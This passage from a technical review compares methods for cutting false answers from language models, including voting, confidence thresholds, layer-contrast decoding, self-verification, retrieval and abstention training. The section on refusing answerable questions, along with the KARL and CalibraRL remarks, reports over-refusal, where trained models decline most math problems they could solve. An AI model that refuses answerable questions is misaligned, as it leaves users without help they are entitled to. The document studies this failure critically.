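Voting raised accuracy for GPT-5.2 and Gemini, lowered it for Claude and hardly changed it for DeepSeek. Claude's loss could easily be chance (p = 0.581), although Mehta concludes that voting harms Claude. Only GPT-5.2's gain with five samples was statistically significant (p = 0.031). That gain is weak evidence, because eight independent comparisons would produce at least one significant result about a third of the time if voting had no effect.

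The accuracy figures are also suspect. A score of 78% on school arithmetic is low for GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, especially when DeepSeek got 98%. When Mehta's program found no recognizable answer format, it took the last number in the response, so it may have misread some correct answers.

Loo (2025), in *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, argues that voting is now mostly a waste of compute. In these tests, a second model picked the most consistent answer, whereas voting normally uses a program to count the answers. On HotpotQA, 20 samples raised the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite by 0.4 points. On the mathematics set MATH-500, 15 samples raised the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 98% to 99.6%. Loo considers this 1.6-point gain too small to justify 15 times the compute. But it removed four-fifths of the errors, which may justify the compute where errors have serious consequences.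 That proportion is uncertain because the results changed on only a handful of problems.

Voting among sampled answers can raise average accuracy on hard questions even when it makes a right answer less likely on most of them. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) drew 64 samples for each of 198 GPQA questions. Compared with a single sample, voting with Qwen2.5-7B lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions but raised average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9%. With Llama 3 8B, it lowered the chance on 65.7% of the questions but raised average accuracy from 27.3% to 31.3%.

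These results are consistent because voting makes a correct answer nearly certain if each sample has a good chance of being right, but almost impossible if that chance is small. Voting counts as harmful whenever the most common answer is wrong but some samples are right. For Qwen, the most common answer was wrong on about 63% of the questions, so the 57% harm rate mostly reflects the model's low accuracy. The number of false answers depends on the average across questions.

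Bahuguna also tried using agreement among the first eight samples to decide whether to run the full vote. If at least six agreed, the system returned their answer, and otherwise it voted over all 64. This saved about a third of the samples but left accuracy unchanged, as expected, since an answer with six of the first eight votes will usually win the full vote too.

In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied why wrong answers win votes among a model's sampled answers. They simulated independent votes from each model's usual distribution of answers to a question, estimated from other runs. For five open-weight models, the simulation reproduced nearly all the agreement in runs with a wrong majority. For GPT-4.1, it reproduced 81% to 93% of the agreement on GPQA and 59% to 78% on AIME, a mathematics competition, where differences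 between runs could explain the rest. Wrong majorities therefore seem to come mainly from a stable preference for one wrong answer, so drawing more samples only measures that preference more precisely.

### Declining below a threshold

A system can also compute a confidence for each answer and decline the question if the confidence is below a threshold t. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, and a developer tries several thresholds on sample agreement:

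| Threshold | Coverage | Right answers given | Wrong answers given | Error among answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 60 | 40 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 56 | 24 | 30% |
| 0.8 | 60% | 47 | 13 | 22% |
| 1.0 | 40% | 34 | 6 | 15% |

Raising the threshold from 0.8 to 1.0 withholds seven more wrong answers and 13 more right ones. This is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does about twice as much harm as a right answer does good. The remaining six wrong answers have full agreement, so no agreement threshold can remove them without also removing every right answer.

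*When LLMs Agree* provides real figures for GPQA. Students in a graduate computer science course drew 50 samples per question from the GPT-4.1 models. The author added a small test of Claude Opus 4.7 with ten samples for each of 48 questions. In this table the system answers only if at least 80% of the samples agree:

| Model | Error when answering everything | Coverage | Error among answered | False answers per 100 questions |
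|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 60% | 50% | 50% | 25 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 48% | 59% | 39% | 23 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, chain-of-thought | 42% | 59% | 28% | 17 |
| GPT-4.1 | 52% | 77% | 48% | 37 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42% | 88% | 36% | 32 |

For GPT-4.1, the threshold lowered the number of false answers per 100 questions from 52 to 37. Declining the same share of questions at random would have lowered it to 40, so agreement contributed very little. Agreement helped more with GPT-4.1 mini using chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the model to reason step by step before answering. The threshold lowered that model's false answers from 42 to 17 per 100 questions, while declining at random would have lowered them to 25.

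Thresholding can even select the questions a model is more likely to get wrong. In Bahuguna's data, Llama 3 8B answered only 28.6% of the highest-agreement questions correctly, a lower share than for the lowest-agreement questions. Another confidence signal may do better, but *When LLMs Agree* compared agreement, P(True) and verbalized confidence on 50 GPQA questions and found that none was clearly best.

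A developer can't infer the error rate from the threshold either. If agreement were a calibrated score, answers with agreement of at least 0.8 would be wrong at most 20% of the time, but the error rates in the table run from 28% to 50%. To meet a target error rate, the developer needs labelled questions to set t.

### Contrasting layers and shifting activations

Instead of filtering finished answers, a developer can change how the model writes them. Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *DoLa*, observed that when LLaMA 7B was about to write a name or date, its predictions kept changing in the last layers of the network. Its predictions for words like "was" settled much earlier. They reasoned that the late layers add factual knowledge, and that subtracting an earlier layer's prediction should amplify it. For each token, DoLa takes these steps:

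1. Compute the usual distribution over next tokens, q_N, from the final layer.
2. Compute distributions from a set of earlier layers in the same way, and choose the layer M whose distribution q_M differs most from q_N.
3. Discard tokens with less than a tenth of the top token's probability in q_N.
4. Score each remaining token x by F(x) = log q_N(x) − log q_M(x), and convert the scores into probabilities that sum to one.

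For example, suppose a model is completing a sentence about the capital of Washington State. The final layer gives Seattle a probability of 0.5 and Olympia 0.4, while the earlier layer gives them 0.5 and 0.1. The ratio q_N/q_M is therefore 1 for Seattle and 4 for Olympia. If these are the only candidates, Olympia's probability becomes 0.8, and the model names the right city.

DoLa raised the main TruthfulQA score of LLaMA models with 7 to 65 billion parameters by 12 to 17 points. That score multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones, and "I have no comment" counts as truthful. The 33-billion-parameter model gained the most because it declined 8% of questions instead of 38%, but its share of truthful answers fell from 62.5% to 56.4%, so it gave more false answers. The share of truthful answers rose by 4 to 12 points on the other three models.

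Inference-time intervention changes a model's activations while it writes. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, started from a finding that a probe on LLaMA 7B could classify answers as true or false far more accurately than the model could answer truthfully. They fitted a probe to each attention head, one of the parallel units that pass information between tokens, and selected the heads whose probes were most accurate. For each one, they computed the direction from the average activation on false answers to the average on true ones. The method shifts the head's activations in that direction. A stronger shift makes answers more truthful, but the model also says "I have no comment" more often.

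This method needs labelled answers to find the directions, so it is an add-on fitted to data. DoLa depends less on labels. Chuang and colleagues used validation data to choose which range of layers to contrast, and *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same step. Training-free methods are also not sharply separate from trained ones, since Li and colleagues show that a developer can write the activation shift permanently into the model's bias terms, which are part of its weights.

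Li and colleagues also compared several uses of the same labels, about 40 TruthfulQA questions, on LLaMA 7B:

| Method | Truthful | Truthful × informative |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.6% | 30.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 47.1% | 36.1% |
| Inference-time intervention | 49.1% | 43.5% |
| Labelled examples in the prompt | 49.5% | 49.5% |
| Examples in the prompt plus intervention | 53.5% | 51.4% |

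Putting the examples in the prompt worked better than training on them. All three methods gave truthful answers about equally often, but fine-tuning produced more uninformative answers. The comparison used few questions, which favours prompting, because fine-tuning can use thousands of examples and a prompt can't hold that many.

These early gains may not carry over to models that already follow instructions well. Sun (2026), in *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, tested Llama 3 8B Instruct, which gives truthful and informative answers about 60% of the time with normal decoding. All seven versions of DoLa scored slightly below normal decoding (58% to 60%, against 61%), and so did the best version of inference-time intervention (56%, against 58%). Sun had to reimplement both methods and used only 100 to 200 questions, so the results don't show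 that the methods do harm, but gains as large as the original ones would probably have been visible.

A combined score can also hide a reduction in false answers. Sun tested contrastive decoding, which subtracts the predictions of a weaker model instead of those of an earlier layer. On 100 questions, the share of untruthful answers fell from 34% to 7%, while the share both truthful and informative barely changed (59% to 57%). Truthful but uninformative answers rose from 7% to 36%, so the method works much like abstention.

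Tests of newer layer-based methods still use small open models. *Active Layer-Contrastive Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Model Generation* (2025) uses models such as Llama 3.1 8B, and *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models Via Decoder Layer Skipping* (2026) uses Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. It is unclear how much these methods would help a frontier model. Customers who only receive text from a commercial model can't apply them.

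### Checking questions and self-critique

A model may get a fact wrong in a long answer but right when asked about it directly. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, use this to let a model correct its own draft:

1. The model drafts an answer.
2. It writes questions that would check the facts in the draft.
3. It answers those questions in a new prompt that doesn't contain the draft.
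4. It rewrites the draft in light of the answers.

In one example, ChatGPT listed Hillary Clinton among politicians born in New York. When asked separately where she was born, it answered Chicago, and the final list left her out. Step 3 hides the draft because a model tends to repeat an earlier claim when that claim is in its prompt.

On 56 questions that asked for lists of people with a given profession and birthplace, the method raised the share of Llama 65B's listed names that were correct from 17% to 36%. The average number of wrong names per list fell from 2.95 to 0.68, but the number of right names also fell, from 0.59 to 0.38, so the method worked mostly by removing names. On questions with several short answers, it also added correct answers that had been missing, raising the share of correct answers found from 38% to 46%.

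Chain-of-Verification adds no information from outside the model. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that it may therefore confirm a wrong answer. For example, if ChatGPT had given New York as Clinton's birthplace during the check, the wrong answer would have passed.

Sun tested a simpler related method, self-critique, in which Llama 3 8B Instruct reviews and rewrites its answer. On all 817 TruthfulQA questions, the share of truthful and informative answers rose by 3.1 points when Llama 3.3 70B judged them and by 2.7 when a large Qwen model did, but fell by 3.9 points when GPT-6 Astra judged the same texts. The judges' scores differed mainly on revisions that were longer than the draft. Revisions were allowed twice as many tokens as drafts, and most drafts had stopped mid-sentence, so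 some of the apparent gain may come from finishing the answer. On shorter revisions, there was no clear difference under any judge.

Chain-of-thought prompting did better, raising the score from 61% to 73% on 200 TruthfulQA questions, although Sun could not repeat the scoring with other judges. On TriviaQA, the gain was about 16 points for Qwen2.5-7B, 6 for Llama 3 8B and 2 for Llama 3.3 70B, whose accuracy was already 90%. Reasoning models write out their steps without being asked, so they probably already get most of this gain. Chain-of-thought prompting doesn't always help models recall facts. In Dhuliawala and colleagues' list test, it more than doubled the number of wrong names Llama 2 70B gave.

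### Long answers

Voting and thresholds don't work well when applied to a long answer as a whole. Voting fails because there are no matching answers to count. If an answer makes ten claims and each is independently 90% likely to be right, all ten are right only 35% of the time, so a system that withheld every answer containing an error would withhold most of them.

Pesaranghader and Li (2026), in *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models*, recommend splitting text into single facts and measuring the uncertainty of each. A system can then delete or qualify claims with too little agreement. For example, if a report states that a bank's profit rose in the second quarter, and four of five answers to a direct question confirm this, the claim has an agreement of 0.8, regardless of the rest of the report.

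Chain-of-Verification is similar but generates one answer per question. Taking five samples for each of ten claims requires 50 short generations on top of the draft, plus splitting the text into claims. Splitting can also remove context that a claim needs. For example, "He resigned in May" can't be checked without the name and year.

### Adding information

Outside information can correct errors that the model makes every time. One source is a second model, since Tan and colleagues found that consistent errors on trivia and science questions often differ between models. *When LLMs Agree* found more overlap on GPQA. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14 of 46 questions, and on ten of those they chose the same wrong option, about twice as many as expected from their general preferences among the options. They also tended to be confident in these shared errors, so agreement between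 two companies' models does not prove that an answer is right.

A retrieval system searches a collection or the web before the model answers and puts the most relevant passages in the prompt. This is particularly useful for facts that changed after training, which sampling more answers cannot recover.

How much search helps depends on how often it finds a good passage. Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly without search. Search finds a good passage for 80% of the questions, and the model answers 95% of those correctly. The rest are harder, and it answers 40% of them correctly. Overall accuracy rises to 84%, and 12 of the remaining 16 percentage points of error come from questions where the search failed. Declining to answer when no passage supports an answer would remove most of those errors but also lose 8 points of correct answers.

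A system can also retrieve documents after the model has answered, to check the answer. Pesaranghader and Li give the example of a model that states a central bank's interest rate as 4.25% when the latest official figure is 5.00%. Such checks can still be wrong. In Obeso and colleagues' test, Claude 4 Sonnet with web search caught 81% of errors and wrongly flagged 16% of correct entities. At those rates, if 10% of the entities in a text were wrong, the checker would flag about 8 real errors and 14 correct entities in every 100, so deleting everything it flagged would remove more true statements than false ones.

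## Training models to abstain and to state fewer falsehoods

Retrieval can supply a missing fact, but when the search fails, the model must still guess or decline to answer. Kalai and colleagues argue that models guess because most tests reward guessing. A typical test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even an answer with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than declining. Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they checked gave no credit for "I don't know".

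"Why Language Models Hallucinate" traces hallucinations to pretraining. Birthdays, for example, follow no pattern, so a model can't infer one that it hasn't learned. By the paper's analysis, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the base model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays. Changing the reward would not supply those dates, but it could lead the model to decline to answer instead of inventing them.

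### How the penalty sets a threshold

Suppose a right answer earns 1, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L. If the model's chance of being right is p, answering has an expected reward of

p − L(1 − p) = (1 + L)p − L

This is above zero only if p > L/(1 + L). With L = 0, any guess pays. With L = 1, the model should answer only if its chance of being right is above 50%, and with L = 4 only if it is above 80%. An answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.2 on average when L = 1 but loses 1 when L = 4. The same rule gives the exam penalty of t/(1 − t) mentioned earlier, so a threshold of 0.75 requires a penalty of 3. (Kalai and colleagues print 2 for this case, which would put the threshold at 0.67.)

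Penalizing wrong answers can make abstaining worthwhile, but the model still needs some signal of how likely it is to be right. An alternative to training a model to abstain is therefore to take a model without this training and have it abstain when its confidence falls below a threshold. A fair comparison sets the threshold so that both systems answer the same share of questions.

### Supervised refusal and three-way rewards

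Early methods taught models to refuse by showing them examples. Hanning Zhang and colleagues introduced the best known, R-Tuning, in 2024. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) used a version of it as a baseline in *TruthRL*. They sampled 256 answers to each training question, replaced the reference answer with "I don't know" if all 256 were wrong, and fine-tuned the model on the result. This sets a very low bar for answering, since one right answer in 256 is enough for a question to count as known. The labels also reflect what the model knew before training and don't change as it learns.

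TruthRL uses GRPO with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. This is the case L = 1, so, as *TIAR* (2026) points out, the implied threshold is 50%: answering has a higher expected reward than declining only if the model is more than 50% likely to be right. If one response in a group declines and another is wrong, TruthRL gives the one that declines a higher reward, whereas a scheme that gives −1 to both does not distinguish them.

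Wei and colleagues trained on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested on CRAG and three other question-answering datasets, with and without retrieved documents. The table shows averages for Llama 3.1 8B. All figures except those in the two error columns are percentages of all questions. Coverage is the sum of right and false answers.

| Method | No documents: right | False | Error among answered | With documents: right | False | Error among answered |
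|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, prompted | 32.1 | 53.1 | 62% | 37.7 | 54.1 | 59% |
| Fine-tuned on reference answers | 24.8 | 75.2 | 75% | 41.1 | 58.9 | 59% |
| R-Tuning | 19.9 | 33.5 | 63% | 40.1 | 48.8 | 55% |
| Reward for correctness only | 36.7 | 63.3 | 63% | 52.2 | 47.7 | 48% |
| TruthRL | 31.0 | 20.5 | 40% | 44.4 | 18.8 | 30% |

Without documents, R-Tuning removed 37% of the wrong answers and 38% of the right ones, so it did no better than declining questions at random. It was more selective on Qwen2.5 7B, where the error rate on answered questions fell from 73% to 54%.

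Without documents, TruthRL's gain came from declining to answer more often. False answers fell by 33 points and correct answers fell by one. With documents, false answers fell by 35 points and correct answers rose by seven, so the model answered more questions correctly and also declined more often. A model may learn to answer some questions correctly while it stops answering others it used to get right, and these changes can cancel out in the totals.

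Wei and colleagues attribute TruthRL's gains to better recognition of what the model doesn't know, but in one of their tests, most of the improvement came from better answers. On questions comparing two named things, false answers fell from 39.8% to 16.5% and right answers rose from 49.5% to 68.9%, while abstentions rose only from 10.7% to 14.6%. The main comparisons don't include the untrained model with a confidence threshold, a baseline that would show how much training improved the model's ability to choose which questions to decline.

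### The same coverage without abstention training

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, ran that comparison. They also separated the two ways that training can lower the error among answered questions. If r₀ is the original model's error rate and c is the coverage, then

error among answered = r₀/c − G_ans − ((1 − c)/c) × G_dis

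G_ans is the number of wrong answers corrected minus the number of right answers made wrong, divided by the number of questions answered. G_dis is the share of declined questions that the original model got wrong.

For example, suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong and a system declines to answer 30 of them. If the model got 24 of those 30 wrong, G_dis is 0.8 and 16 errors remain among 70 answers, an error rate of 23%. If training also corrects a net four of the remaining answers, 12 errors remain and the error rate falls to 17%. A threshold on the untrained model can't produce this second reduction because it doesn't change the answers.

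One comparison, across three models and three factual datasets, set thresholds on the untrained model's confidence so that its coverage matched TruthRL's. With semantic entropy as the confidence measure, the untrained model chose which questions to decline as well as TruthRL did, with an average G_dis of 84.6% against 84.3%. With token probability, it averaged only 59.5%. TruthRL still had a lower error at the same coverage because its answers were better, with an average G_ans of 5.1%. It also needs only one response per question, while semantic entropy needs several.

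These results suggest training models for accuracy and using a threshold to decide when they abstain. Zhang and colleagues call this approach TAPS (Train for Accuracy, then Post-hoc Select). They trained each model with GRPO to answer correctly, with no reward for declining, and then fitted a probe to its hidden states. At matched coverage, TAPS's average error was 1.5 points lower than TruthRL's, 8.1 points lower than R-Tuning's and 9.4 points lower than that of UCPO, a reinforcement learning method with an adjustable abstention reward.

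TAPS beat TruthRL in 17 of 27 comparisons, which could easily happen by chance, so the results don't establish that TAPS is better. But even a tie weakens the case for abstention training, because a developer can change TAPS's threshold at any time. Accuracy training often made the model's own confidence signals less informative, so the probe had to be fitted again afterward. TAPS also needs access to the finished system's hidden states, at least in the version with a probe.

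### Training for long answers

For long answers, training can target single claims, as the training-free checks do. One approach is preference training on factuality scores, which Katherine Tian and colleagues used in FactTune (2023). *High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)* (2025) describes the procedure:

1. Fine-tune the model on a task such as writing biographies, and sample several answers to each prompt.
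2. Split each answer into single statements and check them with an automatic scorer.
3. Pair more factual answers with less factual ones.
4. Train the model with DPO to prefer the more factual answer in each pair.

If the pairs are scored by the share of statements that are right, a biography with only two statements, both true, ranks above one with ten true statements and two false ones. Training could then reduce falsehoods mainly by making answers shorter. A developer can detect this by also counting the true statements.

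In Wei and colleagues' experiments with documents, preference training with DPO reduced false short answers less than TruthRL did. One round of DPO left 51.1% of answers false. Three rounds with fresh samples lowered this to 31.7%, but a fourth raised it to 42.8%.

HALT trains a model only on what it can already produce. The model writes drafts, and a larger model with access to the correct answer finds the errors in them. For biographies, HALT deletes the false statements. For mathematics, medical questions and code, where each step depends on earlier ones, it replaces everything from the first error onward with "Unsure from here". HALT then fine-tunes the model on the edited drafts. Choosing worse drafts for the training data makes the model more cautious, but each level of caution requires a separate model.

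HALT raised the share of Llama 3 70B's statements or steps that were correct to 87%, from 51% with standard fine-tuning. The model also gave only 25% of the content that full answers would require, about half as much as after standard fine-tuning. These averages imply roughly 25 right and 4 wrong statements or steps for every 100 needed with HALT, compared with 47 right and 45 wrong with standard fine-tuning. The model stated far fewer falsehoods because it said less, although it left out about twice as much false content as true.

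The experiments include a control that truncates ordinary answers to the length of HALT's, to test whether shortening alone is enough. This control doesn't test the stronger training-free alternative of deleting claims with low agreement across samples.

### Letting the user set the threshold

A medical service may need a higher confidence threshold for answering than a trivia game, but training with a fixed penalty builds one threshold into the model. Retraining with a different reward doesn't reliably change it. Wei and colleagues tried rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 for declining, which imply thresholds of 25%, 50% and 75%, and the model declined 15%, 24% and 34% of questions on CRAG with documents. In the TAPS experiments, however, similar changes to TruthRL's reward hardly affected the share of questions the model answered.

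*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He et al., 2026) instead lets the user write a target accuracy p in the prompt. During training, the target varies from question to question, and the reward subtracts p/(1 − p) for a wrong answer. An earlier method, Explicit Risk Thresholding (ERT), used the same reward, but its model's behavior did not change with the target.

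He and colleagues found the cause in GRPO, which subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose two of eight responses abstain and six are wrong. With a penalty of 1 for wrong answers, the adjusted scores are 1.73 for abstaining and −0.58 for a wrong answer. With a penalty of 4, the scores are the same, because the larger penalty increases the standard deviation in the same proportion. The penalty affects these scores only when a group contains right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and such groups were rare.

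Their method, RLEC, omits the division. Questions with high targets can then dominate training, because a target of 0.9 carries a penalty of 9. RLEC therefore multiplies all rewards by (1 − p)ᵇ, where p is the target and b rises from 0 to 1 during training. At b = 1 and p = 0.9, a right answer earns 0.1 and a wrong one loses 0.9. The threshold remains 90%, because multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change which choice is better.

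Two Qwen3 base models were trained on 30,000 mathematics and HotpotQA questions and tested on eight benchmarks. As the target accuracy rose from 10% to 90%, the 4-billion-parameter model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on answered questions rose from about 68% to 81%, short of the 90% target.

RLEC did much worse on obscure facts. On SimpleQA Verified, its accuracy fell short of the target by an average of 0.381, barely better than the 0.389 of an RLVR model not trained to follow targets. He et al. also used a score that gives 1 − p for a right answer, −p for a wrong one and 0 for declining. RLEC scored −0.107 on this benchmark, so a system that declined every question would have done better.

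The RLEC model gave fewer false answers because it declined to answer some questions. When told to answer everything, it got 57.4% right, compared with 58.2% for the RLVR model. The abstentions were selective, though. On competition mathematics, raising a low target removed many wrong answers and almost no right ones.

In the closest test of a threshold, which used the 30-billion-parameter model, removing the answers to which RLCR gave low stated confidence led to about the same error as RLEC at the same coverage. RLEC could reach lower coverage and respond to finer changes in the target, because RLCR's stated confidence came only in steps of 0.1. The main comparisons show that a user can control abstention through the prompt, but they don't include a threshold on a model without the extra training, so they don't show that this control works better than sampling with an adjustable threshold.

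### Rewards that use confidence and retrieved documents

TruthRL gives the same penalty to every wrong answer and the same reward to every abstention. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CalibraRL*, vary both for questions with retrieved documents. Let c be the average probability of the answer's tokens, and let y be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The reward for answering is

R = 2y − 1 − 0.5(c − y)²

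A wrong answer therefore costs 1 if its confidence is near zero and 1.5 if its confidence is 1.

CalibraRL bases the reward for declining on the model's other responses to the same question. Starting from a uniform prior, it uses the numbers of right and wrong answers among those responses to estimate q, the probability that the model's accuracy on the question is below 50%. The reward for declining is 0.5(2q − 1). With two right and six wrong answers, q is 0.91 and the reward is 0.41. With six right and two wrong, the reward is −0.41.

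CalibraRL was compared with other methods on Natural Questions, TriviaQA and HotpotQA, and every method received the same five passages per question. The table shows averages, as percentages of all questions.

| Method | Llama 3 8B: right | False | Qwen2.5 7B: right | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, prompted | 32.9 | 30.7 | 39.4 | 35.3 |
| R-Tuning | 30.5 | 16.1 | 36.1 | 22.7 |
| Reward for correctness only | 53.8 | 46.1 | 55.3 | 44.7 |
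| TruthRL | 42.2 | 20.3 | 38.3 | 22.9 |
| CalibraRL | 36.0 | 14.2 | 40.0 | 19.2 |

Compared with the untrained models, CalibraRL cut false answers by about 16 points on both models, while right answers rose by three points on Llama and less than one on Qwen. Most of the reduction therefore came from answering fewer questions. Compared with TruthRL, CalibraRL gave fewer false answers and slightly more right ones on Qwen. On Llama, both false and right answers were six points lower than with TruthRL, which is worthwhile only if an error does more harm than a right answer does good.

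CalibraRL's training-free baselines are a prompt that invites the model to decline and a prompt with examples. Neither sets a threshold on a confidence score, although CalibraRL already computes token probabilities that could serve as the score. It is therefore unclear how much of the gain from training a developer could get by withholding the original model's least confident answers.

CalibraRL also lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) of token probabilities by an average of 31%. That figure covers only answered questions, so part of the improvement may come from the model declining questions it would probably have gotten wrong.

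### One method with and without fine-tuning

Comparisons between different methods change many things at once, which makes the effect of fine-tuning hard to isolate. *HADEMIF* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a method for detecting and reducing hallucinations, allows a cleaner test because it works both with a frozen model and during fine-tuning. It trains two small networks that together adjust the probabilities of the next token. One uses properties of the output, such as token probabilities and the similarity of three responses, and the other uses hidden states. With the model frozen, only these networks are trained. In the fine-tuned version, training alternates between the networks and LoRA adapters on the model.

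The table shows averages for Llama 2 7B over five short-answer datasets. The first column is accuracy on the most confident half of the answers, so every method has the same coverage.

| Method | Accuracy at 50% coverage | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, token probability | 45.1% | 0.118 |
| Untrained, self-consistency | 51.3% | 0.125 |
| R-Tuning | 42.8% | 0.163 |
| HADEMIF, frozen model | 52.0% | 0.070 |
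| HADEMIF, fine-tuned model | 54.1% | 0.058 |

The add-on produced 77% of the gain in accuracy over token probability and 80% of the gain in ECE. Fine-tuning produced the rest. In ConfTuner, a classifier on the frozen model also achieved most of the improvement.

Self-consistency, which uses no labels, came within 0.7 points of the HADEMIF add-on's accuracy and within 2.8 points of fine-tuned HADEMIF's. It was clearly ahead on WikiQA, which has sentence-length answers. When at least half the answers given had to be right, self-consistency could answer 62% of the questions and fine-tuned HADEMIF only 34%. R-Tuning did worse than a token-probability threshold on the untrained model, partly because it gives only two levels of confidence. These results come from an old 7-billion-parameter model, but they show how much a training method can appear to gain when the comparison leaves out sampling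 methods such as self-consistency.

### Refusing answerable questions

Training to abstain can make a model decline questions that it could answer. Wei and colleagues tested their trained Llama models on GSM8K, a set of school math problems of a kind absent from the training data. The original model solved 83.0% of the problems. After R-Tuning, it declined 91.3% and solved 2.4%. When trained with TruthRL instead, it declined only 2.7% and solved 84.6%.

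Reinforcement learning can fail in the same way if the grader is too strict. When Wei and colleagues replaced TruthRL's language-model grader with a rule-based one, the model declined about 96% of CRAG questions and got none right. A grader that rejects correct answers because of their wording gives the model too little reward for answering, so the model learns to abstain.

*KARL* (2026) describes another way training can cause excessive refusal. Early in training, many groups of responses contain only wrong answers and abstentions, so the updates push the model toward abstaining before it has found any right answers. Once every response in a group is an abstention, all the rewards are equal and the group provides no learning signal. The model can then get stuck abstaining, even on questions it could have learned to answer.

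A developer should also check how often the original model refuses unnecessarily. CalibraRL resampled questions that the original Llama 3 8B had declined, and for some of them the model's attempted answers were right more than half the time. A test that reports only false answers would miss these unnecessary refusals and any that training adds.

### Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts

Training a model to give correct answers can also increase hallucination. Gekhman and colleagues studied fine-tuning on new facts in 2024. According to Kalai and colleagues' summary, they found that hallucination can fall at first and later rise. Models learn unfamiliar facts more slowly than facts that agree with what they already know. A plausible explanation for the later rise is that the model learns to state answers it has no other basis for, and then does the same on new questions.

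Wei and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Fine-tuning Llama on reference answers without documents in the prompt raised false answers from 53.1% to 75.2%. Part of the increase probably came from the model no longer declining to answer, but correct answers also fell, from 32.1% to 24.8%. When the prompt included documents, which often contain the answer, fine-tuning raised correct answers from 37.7% to 41.1%. However, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of unfamiliar facts. Fine-tuning may also have taught the model to answer without reasoning, which would help explain why its GSM8K score fell from 83.0% to 16.3%.

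HALT trains a model on its own drafts to avoid unfamiliar material, but a preliminary test found no general benefit from this. On mathematics, medical questions and code, the researchers fine-tuned four models on either reference answers or the best of five drafts, without removing errors. Reference answers gave a higher share of correct statements or steps in 10 of 12 comparisons, usually by a few points. The test left out biographies, the task that depends most on recalling facts. The case for avoiding unfamiliar answers is therefore stronger when a model must recall facts than when it can work out a solution or read it in a document.

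## Whether gains carry over to new tasks and new models

A developer usually trains a confidence method on one set of questions and one version of a model. Users then ask other kinds of questions, and a new version often replaces the model within months. Either change can eliminate a trained method's advantage over sampling.

### Four kinds of change

Researchers tend to call any unfamiliar test "out-of-domain", but four different things can change, and each affects the methods differently.

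| Change | Trained confidence or probe | Rescaling curve | Sample agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| New topics, same format | May depend on which topics were hard in training | Fails if the same score now implies a different accuracy | Needs no refitting, but consistent errors may be more common |
| New task format | May not produce useful confidence in the new form | Needs a score on the same scale | Needs a new way to group answers, and a short list of options raises agreement |
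| New accuracy level | Stays too close to the training average | Too high on harder questions, too low on easier ones | Moves with difficulty, but often not far enough |
| New model version | Uses internal features that may have changed | Reflects the old version's error rate | Comes from the new version, but its bias may differ |

The accuracy level matters because a trained confidence estimate stays close to the model's average accuracy in training when the input contains little information about a question. If the model got 40% right in training, its confidence on such a question will be near 0.4, even on a test where it gets 80% right. Sample agreement doesn't depend on a training average, but it can still be too high when the model gives the same wrong answer repeatedly.

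Many tests make several of these changes at once. RLCR's out-of-domain tests, for example, changed the topics, the format and the accuracy level, so it is hard to tell which change caused RLCR's losses.

### New topics and a new task

Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, tested new topics and a new task separately. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3.1 70B to state a confidence, using these targets:

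1. Measure the sample agreement s on each question from ten answers.
2. Find a(s), the accuracy on all questions in the dataset with that agreement.
3. Train the model to give the most common answer with confidence a(s), plus random noise of up to 0.05 in either direction.

An agreement of 0.8 might thus become a target of 0.35. In a second task, the model was given two questions and trained to choose the one it was more likely to answer correctly, using the question with the higher agreement as the target.

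The training questions came from GSM8K, TriviaQA and MMLU-Pro (hard exam questions). The table shows GPT-4.1 mini's stated confidence on three datasets it had not trained on, including MetaMedQA (medical questions) and LegalBench (legal questions).

| Training | TruthfulQA: AUROC | ECE | MetaMedQA: AUROC | ECE | LegalBench: AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | 0.10 | 0.71 | 0.23 | 0.58 | 0.33 |
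| Stating a confidence | 0.73 | 0.18 | 0.75 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.20 |
| Comparing two questions | 0.63 | 0.13 | 0.69 | 0.27 | 0.58 | 0.27 |
| Both tasks | 0.76 | 0.13 | 0.79 | 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.15 |

Training on stated confidence raised AUROC by an average of 0.05 on other datasets, compared with 0.17 on new questions from the training datasets. ECE fell by an average of only 0.03 on the other datasets, compared with 0.57 on the new questions, and it rose from 0.10 to 0.18 on TruthfulQA.

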